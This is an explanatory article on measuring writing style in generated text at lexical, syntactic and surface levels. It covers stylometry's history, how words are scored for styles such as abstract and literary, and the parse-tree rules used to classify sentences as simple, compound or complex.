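# Judging Generated Text by Word Choice, Sentence Structure and Surface Statistics

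## How writing style came to be counted at three levels

The three-level framework is a method for judging how closely a machine's text matches the style of a body of human writing. An evaluator describes each side with a few numbers each for word choice (the lexical level), sentence structure (the syntactic level), and punctuation and length (the surface level), then computes the distance between the two sets. A small distance means the styles are similar.

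*A Lexical, Syntactic, and Semantic Perspective for Understanding Style in Text* (Verma and Srinivasan, 2019) introduced the three levels to describe the writing of authors such as Abraham Lincoln and Charles Dickens. *Adapting Language Models for Non-Parallel Author-Stylized Rewriting* (Syed, Verma and colleagues, 2019; published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2020) used the levels to test software that rewrites text in the style of a chosen author. *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (Liu, Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) reused the test on versions of the language model LLaMA-2 fine-tuned (trained further) on the books of ten authors.

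### What stylometry counts

The framework belongs to stylometry, the measurement of writing style by counting features of texts, which has traditionally been used to determine who wrote a text. *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods* (Stamatatos, 2008) traces this work back to Mendenhall, who in 1887 compared writers by word length. The most influential study came in 1964, when Mosteller and Wallace analyzed the Federalist Papers, a series of American political essays, twelve of which both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had claimed. They compared how often each man used a small set of common words such as "and" and "to", and could tell the two apart by the frequencies. Such words, which hold a sentence together but say little about its subject, are called function words, and stylometry still relies mainly on them.

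A corpus is a collection of texts gathered for study, such as all the novels of one writer. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are the words, numbers and punctuation marks it will count. "It rained every day for a week", with its full stop, makes eight tokens. Counting tokens gives word frequencies and, once a program has found where sentences end, sentence lengths. Questions about grammar need a parser, a program that works out how the words of a sentence group into phrases and clauses. It produces a parse tree, a branching diagram with the whole sentence at the top and the single words at the bottom. The tree for the rain sentence divides first into the subject "it" and the rest, which divides again. From the tree, a program can tell whether a sentence has one clause or several, and whether one clause depends on another.

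### Style, register and topic

Two concepts related to style complicate all such counting. The closer one is register, which varies with the circumstances and purpose of writing, whereas style is usually defined as the language habits of a person or group (Yang and Carpuat, 2025, *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*). A personal letter and an academic article therefore differ in register even when the same person writes both.

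The line between style and register is less firm than the definitions suggest. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, compared 130 opinion columns by William Hague with 130 by Charles Moore, two conservative British columnists of similar age and education who both wrote for the *Daily Telegraph*. He ran a stylometric analysis and, separately, a register analysis, which also counts grammatical forms but explains them by their function (past-tense verbs are common in stories because stories recount past events). Both analyses distinguished the two men's writing, and in nearly the same ways. Grieve concluded that stylometry works because authors write in subtly different registers. He also doubted a standard explanation, repeated by Stamatatos, that writers choose function words unconsciously, because someone has probably read every word of a carefully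 edited text many times. Two columnists are weak evidence for a general theory, but the result suggests that style may be hard to measure separately from register.

A writer also has more than one style. *Consistent yet Contextual* (November 2026) reports that authors vary more when they write in diverse contexts and that in most settings their style drifts as they age. Writers did not shift their style when replying to someone else, which surprised the researchers. Because of this variation, a single list of numbers for a target author is an average over several styles, and the paper warns that methods that look only at single documents can misattribute texts.

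Style is also hard to separate from topic. If one candidate author writes about politics and another about sport, as in an example from Stamatatos, the words that best separate them will be about politics and sport. Counting function words was meant to avoid this problem, but content words also carry something of the author. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained language models on one author's works at a time, after replacing every function word with a placeholder, and the models still learned author-specific patterns for six of the eight authors. An experiment like that cannot distinguish an author's preference for certain words from a preference for certain subjects.

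Neural networks can also mistake subject matter for style, because an author tends to return to the same subjects. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes how Wegmann and colleagues addressed this in style embeddings, vectors that a network produces so that texts in the same style lie close together. They trained the network to contrast texts by different people from the same conversation or forum, where subject matter is less useful for telling authors apart. The resulting embeddings depended less on content than earlier ones, but this does not mean they were fully independent of it.

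### A target without a ready-made test

The framework responded most directly to a gap in how researchers tested style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning. A common scheme, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2018, checks whether the output preserves the content and measures how strongly it takes on the target style. Most of the work then dealt with sentiment (turning a bad review into a good one) or formality, and for both, researchers could use existing classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. For some of these tasks they also had parallel data, pairs of texts with the same content in the two styles. Yang and Carpuat have since pointed out that sentiment is arguably closer to content than to style, and formality closer to register, so even the tasks with these resources were only loosely about style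 in the linguists' sense.

Syed and colleagues described an author's style as a mixture of many small linguistic choices, and no ready classifier existed for it. Parallel data were scarce too. Shakespeare is an exception because modern English versions of his lines exist, and in 2017 Jhamtani and colleagues used them to train a system that turned modern English into Shakespearean. To judge how Shakespearean the output was, they fell back on a content-preservation score. Such scores, of which BLEU is the best known, count the words and word sequences that the output shares with a reference text. When the reference is Shakespeare's own line, a high overlap means that the system has recovered his wording as well as his meaning, so the score can stand in for a measure of style. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov did the same for poetry. This method requires an original to compare with, and none exists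 for, say, a hotel's front desk described in the style of Dickens.

Syed and colleagues got round this by comparing bodies of text, which doesn't require matched pairs of sentences. The evaluator computes one style profile (the list of numbers) for everything the target author wrote and another for everything the system produced.

They overstated part of their case when they wrote that no one could build a classifier for author style in their setting. Attributing a text to one of several known authors is a classification task, and people had been doing it for years. In 2019, Verma and Srinivasan themselves added their features to an existing attribution model, which then picked the right author of a film review, out of 62, nearly 98 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues later trained a classifier on their ten authors and reported its accuracy next to the three distances. The better argument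 for the framework is that an evaluator can see from a profile that the sentences are too short or the vocabulary too formal, while a classifier only gives the likely author.

### Where the levels came from

The idea that style shows at several levels of language is much older than the framework. In *Investigating English Style* (1969), David Crystal and Derek Davy described texts at levels ranging from sounds and letters through grammar and vocabulary to meaning. They acknowledged that they had chosen which levels to use, and how many, according to what was convenient for the task. Crystal later said the book was meant to offer one procedure that would work for any variety of English, not a typology of styles.

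DiMarco and Hirst (1988), in *Stylistic Grammars in Language Translation*, brought the division of style into levels to computing. They wanted French-to-English translation software to preserve style as well as meaning, and they planned a set of formal rules with lexical, syntactic and semantic branches. About twenty stylistic elements sat above these branches, describing features such as whether a sentence keeps its normal order or is interrupted in the middle. Goals such as clarity and concreteness sat above the elements. For example, an interruption at the start of a sentence followed by one in the middle counts against clarity. They studied the style a group of writers shares, as in newspaper reporting, and expressly excluded individual style, because a translation system handles large amounts of similar text in which one writer's quirks matter less. Their work nevertheless contributed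 a good deal to the division now used to measure how closely a text resembles a single novelist's writing.

Verma and Srinivasan kept the lexical, syntactic and semantic levels and sorted individual stylistic devices into them. The choice between "home" and "residence" is lexical, while the choice between a loose sentence, which puts its most important clause first, and a periodic one, which puts it last, is syntactic. They also added sentence length, word length, paragraph length and punctuation as surface elements. One of their examples is the Oxford comma, which the American Psychological Association requires and the Associated Press advises against.

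Verma and Srinivasan also tested whether the levels carry separate information. Adding thirteen features (four lexical, six syntactic and three surface) to an older attribution model raised its accuracy by between 2 and 5 percentage points on four collections of legal judgments, news stories and film reviews. The lexical and syntactic features each added about 1 to 3 points alone. The surface features added at most 0.13 points, which Verma and Srinivasan attributed to the older model already having many surface features.

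Syed and colleagues then kept the surface, lexical and syntactic levels, using feature lists and distances that later sections describe. Liu and colleagues used the same levels with their own feature list, describing the lexical level as word choice, the syntactic level as the complexity of sentence structure, and the surface level as a text's statistical features. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) still treats levels separately. Its experiments use one prompt that asks a model to change a text's vocabulary and another that asks it to reverse the syntax by making long sentences short or short sentences long. Both prompts ask the model to preserve the meaning.

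Other divisions would have worked equally well. Stamatatos sorts stylometric features into five categories (lexical, character, syntactic, semantic and application-specific). He classes sentence length as lexical, punctuation counts as character features and paragraph length as application-specific, so the framework's surface level is split among three of his categories.

### The level that dropped out

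Semantic style is the way a writer presents a meaning. Verma and Srinivasan contrast "He was not very often on time" with "He usually came late". The two sentences state much the same fact, but the first is hesitant and the second is firm. Verma and Srinivasan found no clear way to quantify such contrasts and called the problem open. Instead, they ran a parser that labels the things a text mentions with the roles they play. In Lincoln's writing, "nation" often appeared in the role of a living thing, and in Oscar Wilde's, "people" were often objects of affection or disaffection. But "nation" reflects Lincoln's subject at least as much as his manner, so a distance computed from such labels would have measured topic along with style.

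Stamatatos had already noted that the deeper the analysis a feature needs, the less accurately it can be measured. In 2008, software could split sentences and tag parts of speech well, but it could not yet do full parsing or semantic analysis adequately on unrestricted text, so very few stylometric studies had tried semantic features.

Syed and colleagues gave no reason of their own for leaving out the semantic level. Their introduction says that style appears at the lexical, syntactic and semantic levels, but their evaluation uses surface, lexical and syntactic levels. They credit the second list to linguists including DiMarco and Hirst, but DiMarco and Hirst's own scheme has a semantic branch and no surface one. DiMarco (1994) had argued that style is more than surface appearance and conveys a good deal of meaning.

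### Can style come apart from meaning?

Verma and Srinivasan used five short sentences about chocolates and rain to test whether writers add style to a meaning that is already complete. If they did, dropping the semantic level would matter little.

Replacing "tasty" with "palatable" makes "Chocolates, although tasty, can kill you" more literary and changes its meaning only slightly, though palatable food may be merely acceptable. Verma and Srinivasan class shortening the sentence to "Chocolates can kill you" as a syntactic difference, but this also removes the claim that chocolates taste good. Their remaining pair is "A period of unfavorable weather set in" and "It rained every day for a week". Both could describe the same week, but only the second mentions rain.

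They concluded that style helps create meaning as well as express it, and that the two become harder to separate from words to syntax to semantics. They were criticizing style-transfer systems that first extract a neutral meaning from a sentence and then rewrite it in a new style. Such a system can replace "tasty" with "palatable" but cannot handle the other changes. Even the example they offered as cleanly separable is doubtful. They paired "I shall always remember my first visit to Boston" with "My first visit to Boston will always be remembered", which leaves out who remembers.

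DiMarco and Hirst (1990) had reached a similar view from translation, holding in *Accounting for Style in Machine Translation* that a significant part of any text's meaning lies in its author's style. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) still lists the relationship between style and meaning as an open question, and cites work in which researchers found it hard to move stylistic features from one text to another without changing the content.

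The framework can produce a number without settling this question, because it counts over whole corpora and never holds meaning fixed. The difficulty returns when someone interprets the count. Lincoln's profile leans towards abstract words such as "freedom" and "respect", and Rudyard Kipling's towards concrete ones such as "gongs" and "torch". This is partly a difference in temperament and partly a difference in subject, since Lincoln wrote about politics and Kipling wrote stories for children. A program that imitated Lincoln's manner perfectly but wrote about kitchens could still differ from him at the lexical level.

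The syntactic and surface counts that Syed and colleagues use also cannot distinguish the rain sentences, because each has seven words, a single clause and no comma. Only the measure of abstract against concrete vocabulary might distinguish them. The Boston sentences have nine words and one clause each, and the counts do not record the switch from active to passive.

The framework's creators accepted these gaps. Verma and Srinivasan wrote that they did not aim to quantify every element they discussed, and Syed and colleagues called their lists "not exhaustive" and merely indicative. Those lists contain fourteen measures, of which four are lexical, five syntactic and five surface. Stamatatos quotes an estimate that researchers had proposed nearly 1,000 measures of style by the late 1990s, and a Dutch study of 2007 built about 900,000 features from syntax alone. The most conspicuous omission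 from the fourteen is function words, which Mosteller and Wallace used to distinguish Hamilton's writing from Madison's.

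## Measuring word choice

Syed and colleagues describe an author's word choice with four numbers, which place it on scales from subjective to objective, concrete to abstract, literary to colloquial, and formal to informal. The scales come from Julian Brooke and Graeme Hirst at the University of Toronto, who were building a dictionary that would record a word's style instead of its meaning. *Hybrid Models for Lexical Acquisition of Correlated Styles* (Brooke and Hirst, 2013) defined the first six kinds of word in the table below. The last two come from *Automatic Acquisition of Lexical Formality* (Brooke, Wang and Hirst, 2010).

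| Kind of word | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | strongly emotional, or reflecting a personal opinion | gorgeous, depraved |
| Objective | emotionally distant, avoiding any personal opinion | residence (for "home"), occupied (for "busy") |
| Concrete | for things and events that people can see, hear, smell or touch | shove, lamppost |
| Abstract | for ideas that take psychological or cultural knowledge to grasp | patriotism, nonchalant |
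| Literary | at home mainly in literature, often old-fashioned or flowery | behold, resplendent |
| Colloquial | at home mainly in very informal settings | cuz, lol |
| Formal | suited to formal settings | moreover, inscrutably |
| Informal | slang, contractions and interjections | wuss, yikes |

### From words to an author's score

Verma and Srinivasan score an author on each scale by dividing the number of words of one kind by the total number of words of both kinds. A writer who uses 300 abstract words and 100 concrete ones scores 0.75 for abstract and 0.25 for concrete. The calculation excludes words of neither kind, so the score doesn't show how many abstract or concrete words a writer uses. Someone with three abstract words and one concrete word in a whole book would also score 0.75 for abstract.

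They computed these shares for ten books by each of five authors:

| Author | Literary | Abstract | Subjective | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham Lincoln | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Mark Twain | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Oscar Wilde | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Rudyard Kipling | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Of the five authors, only Kipling uses more concrete words than abstract ones. The subjective scale separates the authors least, with Lincoln, Twain and Dickens within 0.01 of one another.

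### How a word gets its scores

Counting abstract words requires first scoring every word in the vocabulary for abstractness. Brooke and Hirst started from 900 hand-picked seed words, 150 for each of their six styles. Many seeds fit more than one style, so five people, including Brooke, judged whether each of the 900 words fit each style. A word became a positive example of a style if at least three of the five said yes, and a negative example only if nobody did. If one or two said yes, Brooke and Hirst left the word out for that style. The number of positive examples ranged from 107 for abstract to 258 for subjective.

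The method is based on the assumption that words of the same style tend to appear in the same texts. For example, a blogger who writes "lol" is also likely to write "cuz". Brooke and Hirst looked for words that appear together in 2.46 million social media texts, each with at least 100 different words, from a collection released in 2009. They recorded only whether a word appeared in a text, because how often it appears there matters less for style.

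For each word and each seed, they then computed the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words share a text with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}$$

Here p(x) is the share of texts that contain the word x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. The result is 1 for two words that always appear together, 0 for two that appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 for two that never appear together. The published formula lacks the minus sign in the denominator, so using it as printed reverses the sign of every result.

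As an example with invented numbers, suppose a collection holds one million texts, of which 1,000 contain "lantern", 1,000 contain the concrete seed "lamppost", and 10 contain both. By chance, one text would contain both words, so they occur together ten times as often as expected. With base-10 logarithms, the numerator is 1. The denominator is 5, because 10 in a million is 0.00001. The NPMI is 0.2.

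The raw score for a style is the sum of a word's NPMI values with all the seeds of that style. Raw scores sort words poorly because common and rare seeds produce sums of different sizes. Brooke and Hirst found them hardly better than guessing. To correct this, they first added the number of seeds to each raw score, which makes it non-negative, and divided by the total over the six styles, so that each word has a distribution over styles that sums to 1. They then standardised each share by subtracting the average share that words have for that style and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the shares spread.

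In the invented example, each style has ten seeds and every standard deviation is 0.01:

| Style | Raw score of "lantern" | Raw score plus 10 | Share | Average word's share | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 2 | 12 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Objective | −1 | 9 | 0.150 | 0.160 | −1 |
| Concrete | 1 | 11 | 0.183 | 0.163 | +2 |
| Abstract | −1 | 9 | 0.150 | 0.160 | −1 |
| Literary | 0 | 10 | 0.167 | 0.157 | +1 |
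| Colloquial | −1 | 9 | 0.150 | 0.160 | −1 |

After standardisation, "lantern" scores as concrete and a little literary. Its raw scores make it look subjective, but the average word in this collection has just as large a subjective share, so standardising removes the effect.

The last stage compares words with seeds across all six styles at once. Each word and each seed has a vector of its six standardised scores. Brooke and Hirst built a nearest-neighbour graph by linking every word to its nearest seeds, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The number of neighbours differed by style and was often about 50. One step of label propagation then gives each word a new score for each style, which is the sum of its similarities to the neighbours that are positive examples of that style.

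Suppose that "lantern" has three neighbours, "lamppost" (0.9), "yoke" (0.8) and "shove" (0.7), and that all three are concrete but only "yoke" is also literary. The new scores for "lantern" are 2.4 for concrete, 0.8 for literary and 0 for the rest. Brooke and Hirst got better results when they mixed these scores with the standardised ones, using weights tuned on the training words. With equal weights, "lantern" scores 2.2 for concrete and 0.9 for literary.

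An evaluator still has to convert these scores into an author's share. The scores are graded, some are negative, and the sums from label propagation can exceed 1, so counting "abstract words" requires a cutoff. Verma and Srinivasan define the share as a ratio of word counts in one place and as an average over the author's corpus in another, while Syed and colleagues describe it only as an average. These descriptions include no cutoff or formula for rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1. The omission matters little when one evaluator uses the same program on two corpora, but it makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

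### How reliable the scores are

Agreement among the people who judged the seeds averaged 0.61 over the six styles on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is below the 0.67 that researchers often require of reliable annotation. Only colloquial words, at 0.85, passed the stricter standard of 0.8. Concrete words scored 0.67, subjective 0.63, literary 0.61 and objective 0.55. Abstract words scored only 0.37, although the framework's best-known result is the contrast between Lincoln's abstract words and Kipling's concrete ones.

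Brooke and Hirst suspected that judges disagreed partly because they had to answer yes or no, when style is a matter of degree. They returned to two of the judges with pairs of words and asked which word in each pair had more of the style. The judge had originally given both words the same answer, but every other judge had agreed with that answer for one word and most had disagreed with it for the other. The two judges chose the disputed word 97 per cent of the time when they had said no to both words, and the undisputed word 82.7 per cent of the time when they had said yes to both. Much of the disagreement therefore concerned words in the middle of a scale, which the judges could still put in order. This supports graded scores and counts against any method that turns them back into a plain count of abstract and concrete words.

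To test the algorithm, Brooke and Hirst held back a third of the seeds at a time and scored them as if they were new words. They then paired every held-back word that had a style with every one that lacked it, and checked whether the first scored higher for that style. Guessing would get half the pairs right. The mutual information method ranked 83.0 per cent of the pairs correctly after standardisation and 91.0 per cent after label propagation and mixing. Most of the gain came from literary words, where accuracy rose from 68.4 to 90.2 per cent, and concrete words, where it rose from 73.4 to 90.6 per cent. For subjective words, it rose only from 77.1 to 80.9 per cent.

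Two other methods of scoring words did better than mutual information. Latent semantic analysis did best, at 93.7 per cent. It compresses the record of which words occur in which texts into a few hundred numbers per word and compares words by those numbers. It can relate two words that never share a text but occur with similar words, while mutual information relies on words occurring directly with the seeds. Label propagation closed much of the gap between the two. Verma and Srinivasan, and then Syed and colleagues, nevertheless adopted mutual information, the weakest of the three.

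All these figures probably overstate accuracy. Brooke and Hirst chose the seeds as clear cases and then dropped the disputed words from the test, 194 of the 900 for the abstract style alone. Most words in a novel are not clear cases. When Brooke and colleagues tested formality, a version of latent semantic analysis correctly ordered 98.4 per cent of pairs of extreme words (slang against words like "moreover"), but only 81.9 per cent of 399 pairs of near-synonyms from a guide to word choice, such as "determine" and "ascertain". Word length alone correctly ordered 91.8 per cent of the extreme pairs and 63.7 per cent of the near-synonyms.

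The near-synonym figure is closer to what the framework needs, since most people would call the choice between "determine" and "ascertain" a choice of style. Averaging over a whole corpus cancels out random errors in the scores of individual words but not systematic errors, and the algorithm makes some of those too.

### A citation to the wrong paper

Verma and Srinivasan credit the word-scoring procedure to Brooke and Hirst's *A Multi-Dimensional Bayesian Approach to Lexical Style* (NAACL, June 2013), as do Syed and colleagues. That paper uses neither mutual information nor a nearest-neighbour graph. The procedure they describe is in the *Hybrid Models* paper, presented at IJCNLP that October. Verma and Srinivasan do cite the October paper, but for other points, such as the contrast between "home" and "residence".

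The June paper uses a topic model, which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. Brooke and Hirst set up six topics, one per style, and initially gave all of each topic's probability to its seed words. Two passes over a million blog texts spread some of that probability to words that appeared alongside the seed words. After more passes the results got worse. Brooke and Hirst attributed this to the topics shifting from style towards other differences between the texts.

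The June model ordered 96.2 per cent of pairs correctly when it compared seeds from opposite ends of a scale, but it picked the right style out of all six for only 57.7 per cent of the words. Guessing would be right for about 17 per cent. The model's most common mistake was labelling objective words as abstract.

The June paper also places each word on a scale between two opposite styles. If a word has probability a in one style and b in the opposite style, its position is (a − b)/(a + b), which runs from −1 to 1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this becomes a/(a + b), the same form as the author's share that Verma and Srinivasan report. Anyone who follows their citation can therefore build a working measure of style that runs from 0 to 1 but differs from the one they describe.

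The October method makes no explicit assumption about which styles are opposites, as Brooke (2014) notes in *Computational Approaches to Style and the Lexicon*. This suits a word like "eminent", which was among the hardest subjective words to identify because it is also somewhat objective. Using an author's share brings the opposition back, because any gain for one style is a loss for its opposite.

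Neither 2013 paper covers the fourth scale, which separates formal from informal words. In their 2010 paper, Brooke and colleagues gave each word a formality score between −1 and 1, starting from 105 formal and 138 informal seed words. They used latent semantic analysis after trying mutual information. According to a conference poster by Brooke, Wang and Hirst (2010), mutual information ordered 84.4 per cent of the seed pairs correctly on a one-million-word corpus, compared with 94.2 per cent for latent semantic analysis. On near-synonyms the two methods were about equal, at 73.2 and 73.9 per cent respectively.

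Verma and Srinivasan used mutual information for all eight kinds of word. Their distribution over styles presumably has eight parts instead of the six in Brooke and Hirst's, which would change every score. Neither they nor Syed and colleagues published agreement or accuracy figures for the eight-part version.

The original figures also don't carry over to a new corpus. Verma and Srinivasan compared the contexts in which words appeared in their own 50 books, which contained about 25,000 different words that occurred at least three times. Brooke and Hirst had 1.95 million words, including misspellings. A seed word can't be used to rate other words if it never appears in the corpus, so "lol" would be useless as a seed in a corpus of Dickens's books.

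### Where the scales go wrong

Verma and Srinivasan give "palatable" as a literary word and "tasty" as a colloquial one. Syed and colleagues, including Verma and Srinivasan, use the same pair to illustrate formal and informal words. Both examples are valid because the scales overlap. Brooke and Hirst applied their topic model to the British National Corpus, a large collection of British writing and speech. Literary, abstract and objective scores rose and fell together from text to text, as did colloquial, concrete and subjective scores. The average correlation was 0.83 within each group (1 is perfect agreement) and −0.88 between opposing groups.

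This result fits a theory from linguistics. Helen Leckie-Tarry proposed that register varies mainly along one line, from language that depends on the immediate situation, as in conversation, to language that depends on shared cultural knowledge, as in most writing. Particular styles branch off that line. Formality was not in the model, but the literary and formal shares in the table of five authors show the same pattern, with a correlation of about 0.87, though five authors are very few. Brooke and Hirst had also picked some of their objective seeds because they were the formal alternative in a set of near-synonyms.

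The four scores are therefore partly redundant. An imitation that is too conversational will probably miss the target on several scales at once, and the mean squared error will then count much the same fault several times.

A word's style also depends on its sense. "Cool" is colloquial when it means good and more formal when it means cold. Brooke and colleagues left such words out of their near-synonym test. The annotators of the 900 seeds judged each word in the sense they felt was most common, and Brooke and Hirst said they still had to add word senses. A program that gives every word one score will score "cool" as slang even in "a cool evening" if the slang sense dominated the texts it learned from.

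Changes in usage over time have the same effect. "Gig" is one of the colloquial seeds, but in a Victorian novel a gig is usually a light carriage, which makes it a concrete word and hardly slang. In interviews with 200 lifelong residents of Toronto, Brooke found that young and even middle-aged people almost never said "supper", that "weird" was a young person's way of saying "strange", and that older and educated people preferred "odd". Brooke and Hirst's published scores are based on blogs from the late 2000s and on judges who considered old-fashioned words literary, so any nineteenth-century author is likely to score as literary because of when they wrote. All five authors in the table are on the literary side, including Kipling at 0.61. The scale may still rank the five correctly against each other, but it is a poor guide for comparing a modern text with an older one.

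The most serious problem with the method is that it can mistake subject matter for style. Words may appear in the same texts because they share a style or because they share a subject, and mutual information cannot distinguish the two. Brooke and Hirst found signs of this among the highest-scoring words of their best model. They had taken literary seeds from websites that explain the Bible and *The Lord of the Rings*, and the literary list included "locust" and "sorcerers". The objective list included "coauthors" and "peer-review", and the subjective list included "sitcoms" and "flick", which are things people have opinions about. The topic model rated news in the British National Corpus as more literary than fiction. Brooke and Hirst suggested that this was because news blogs had been the most common formal writing in the training texts.

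Lincoln's "freedom" and Kipling's "rockets" raise the same problem for individual authors, since these words may reflect subject matter rather than style. Syed and colleagues also list "patriotism" among Lincoln's abstract words, and "patriotism" is one of the abstract seeds. The near-synonym test comes closest to a remedy. A writer who uses "acquire" could have written "get" or "snag" about the same event, so the choice depends little on the subject. However, the framework doesn't limit the count to words that had such an alternative.

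### Counting words per sentence

Liu and colleagues kept the name of the lexical level but replaced the measures in it. They say it has seven dimensions but list six, and they describe the result as a list of six numbers. Four are the average numbers of nouns, verbs, adjectives and unique words per sentence. The fifth is the average subjectivity score, and the sixth is the average number of words per sentence with a concreteness score above 3. The concreteness scores come from a 2014 dataset by Brysbaert and colleagues, in which people rated 40,000 English words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete).

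This version avoids several of the difficulties above. It needs no seeds, blog corpus or nearest-neighbour graph. A part-of-speech tagger can do most of the counting, the concreteness ratings come directly from people, and the cutoff for a concrete word is explicit. However, Liu and colleagues don't name a source for the subjectivity score.

But most of what they count is not word choice in Brooke and Hirst's sense. A reader notices a difference between "the palatable soup" and "the tasty soup", but the two phrases have the same number of nouns, verbs, adjectives and unique words. A writer could replace every "home" with "residence" and every "busy" with "occupied" without changing those four counts. The new list has no equivalent of the literary-colloquial and formal-informal scales. The new numbers give some indication of whether a writer packs sentences with nouns or adjectives, which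 is a real feature of style but closer to grammar than to word choice.

Per-sentence counts also rise with sentence length. "The dog barked. The cat ran." has one noun and one verb per sentence. Joining the two sentences with "and" doubles both counts, though "and" is the only new word. Sentence length affects the number of unique words most directly, because a sentence seldom repeats many of its words. The lexical level therefore partly measures the same thing as the surface level, as seen in the 2024 results.

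Counting concrete words per sentence can even reverse a comparison. In Verma and Srinivasan's books, Lincoln averages about 31 words a sentence and Kipling about 19. If 30 per cent of Lincoln's words and 45 per cent of Kipling's had a rating above 3 (invented percentages), Lincoln would have about 9.3 concrete words per sentence and Kipling about 8.7, so Lincoln would come out as the more concrete writer. Dividing each count by the number of words in the sentence would remove this effect. It would also make the numbers more like the shares that Syed and colleagues used, although theirs are shares of the marked words only, not of all the words in a text.

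## Measuring sentence structure

An evaluator sorts every sentence in a corpus into one of five classes and records the share in each. The classes come from school grammar and are based on clauses, which are groups of words with a subject and a verb. An independent clause can stand alone as a sentence ("Tom swore"), and a dependent clause cannot ("because the oil had run dry").

| Class | Clauses | Example |
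|---|---|---|
| Simple | one independent | The lamp went out. |
| Compound | two or more independent | The lamp went out, and Tom swore. |
| Complex | one independent, at least one dependent | The lamp went out because the oil had run dry. |
| Complex-compound | two or more independent, at least one dependent | The lamp went out because the oil had run dry, and Tom swore. |
| Other | none of these patterns | What an idiot! |

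The last example comes from Verma and Srinivasan.

A simple sentence can be long. *Automated Knowledge Graph Construction using Large Language Models and Sentence Complexity Modelling* (Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example by the teacher Phil Atteberry that begins "Being an English teacher with a penchant for syntactical complexity, I love simple sentences". The full sentence has 22 words but is still simple, because the opening phrase has no subject and so doesn't count as a clause in traditional grammar.

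Verma and Srinivasan also counted loose sentences, which put the main clause first, and periodic sentences, which put it at the end. Feng, Banerjee and Choi (2012), in *Characterizing Stylistic Elements in Syntactic Structure*, illustrate the difference with two sentences about Columbus. The loose version opens with "Christopher Columbus finally reached the shores of San Salvador" and then lists the hardships of the voyage, while the periodic version puts the hardships first. Both versions contain the same words, so counting words or parts of speech can't distinguish them.

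Syed and colleagues kept the five classes and left out loose and periodic sentences. Every sentence belongs to exactly one of the five, so their shares add up to 1, as required by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the distance used at this level. A sentence can be both complex and periodic, so adding the shares of loose and periodic sentences would have pushed the total above 1.

### From parse tree to class

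All three evaluations classify each sentence by its parse tree, using an algorithm by Feng and colleagues. A parser labels the branches of the tree, and the algorithm uses only three of these labels: S for a clause, VP for a verb phrase, and SBAR for a subordinate clause. It checks which labels occur directly below the top of the tree, and whether SBAR occurs anywhere in it.

| S directly below the top? | VP directly below the top? | SBAR anywhere? | Class |
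|---|---|---|---|
| yes | either | no | compound |
| yes | either | yes | complex-compound |
| no | yes | no | simple |
| no | yes | yes | complex |
| no | no | either | other |

The next table shows the results of applying these rules by hand to six sentences. The trees follow the conventions of the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed sentences, mostly from news. Developers usually train English parsers on it. NP marks a noun phrase, WHNP a question word such as "who", and SQ the rest of a question.

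| Sentence | Labels below the top | SBAR? | Class by the rules | Class by grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp went out because the oil had run dry. | NP, VP | yes | complex | complex |
| The lamp went out, and Tom swore. | S, S | no | compound | compound |
| Tom climbed the stairs, holding the lamp. | NP, VP | no | simple | simple |
| Holding the lamp, Tom climbed the stairs. | S, NP, VP | no | compound | simple |
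| "The lamp is out," said Tom. | S, VP, NP | no | compound | disputed |
| Who put the lamp out? | WHNP, SQ | no | other | simple |

The rules classify the first three sentences correctly but misclassify the fourth. The Treebank's annotators gave participial phrases such as "holding the lamp" the label S. At the end of a sentence, the phrase usually belongs to the verb phrase, where the rules ignore it. At the front, it sits directly below the top of the parse tree, so the rules classify the sentence as compound. They also classify Atteberry's simple sentence as compound for this reason.

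Dialogue causes a similar problem. Grammar books disagree about whether quoted speech is a dependent clause, but word order shouldn't decide it. The rules count *"The lamp is out," said Tom* as compound but *Tom said, "The lamp is out"* as simple, because in the second sentence the quoted clause belongs to the verb phrase. The first order is very common in novels. Feng and colleagues list the top-level patterns that most distinguish each of five novelists from the others. One of Thomas Hardy's is S, NP, VP, the pattern of a quotation followed by "he said" and of a sentence that opens with a participial phrase. The rules count sentences with this pattern as compound, or as complex-compound if they also contain an SBAR.

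The "other" class mixes fragments with grammatical questions. "Who put the lamp out?" falls into it, but "Did Tom put the lamp out?" counts as simple because it has a verb phrase below the top. Four of the five patterns that most distinguish Dickens are also classed as "other": a bare noun phrase, an interjection, a one-name question, and a question that begins with a word such as "who" or "what".

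### Rules for loose and periodic sentences

To find loose and periodic sentences, the algorithm goes through the branches below the top from left to right until it reaches one that contains an S or an SBAR. The sentence is loose if that branch is the verb phrase and periodic otherwise. For example, "The lamp went out because the oil had run dry" is loose, and "Because the oil had run dry, the lamp went out" is periodic. A sentence with no such branch is neither.

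The rules as printed classify both Columbus sentences as neither loose nor periodic, because the hardships in them are noun phrases, such as "the threat of mutiny", rather than clauses. The rules therefore fail on the pair that Feng and colleagues used to explain the distinction.

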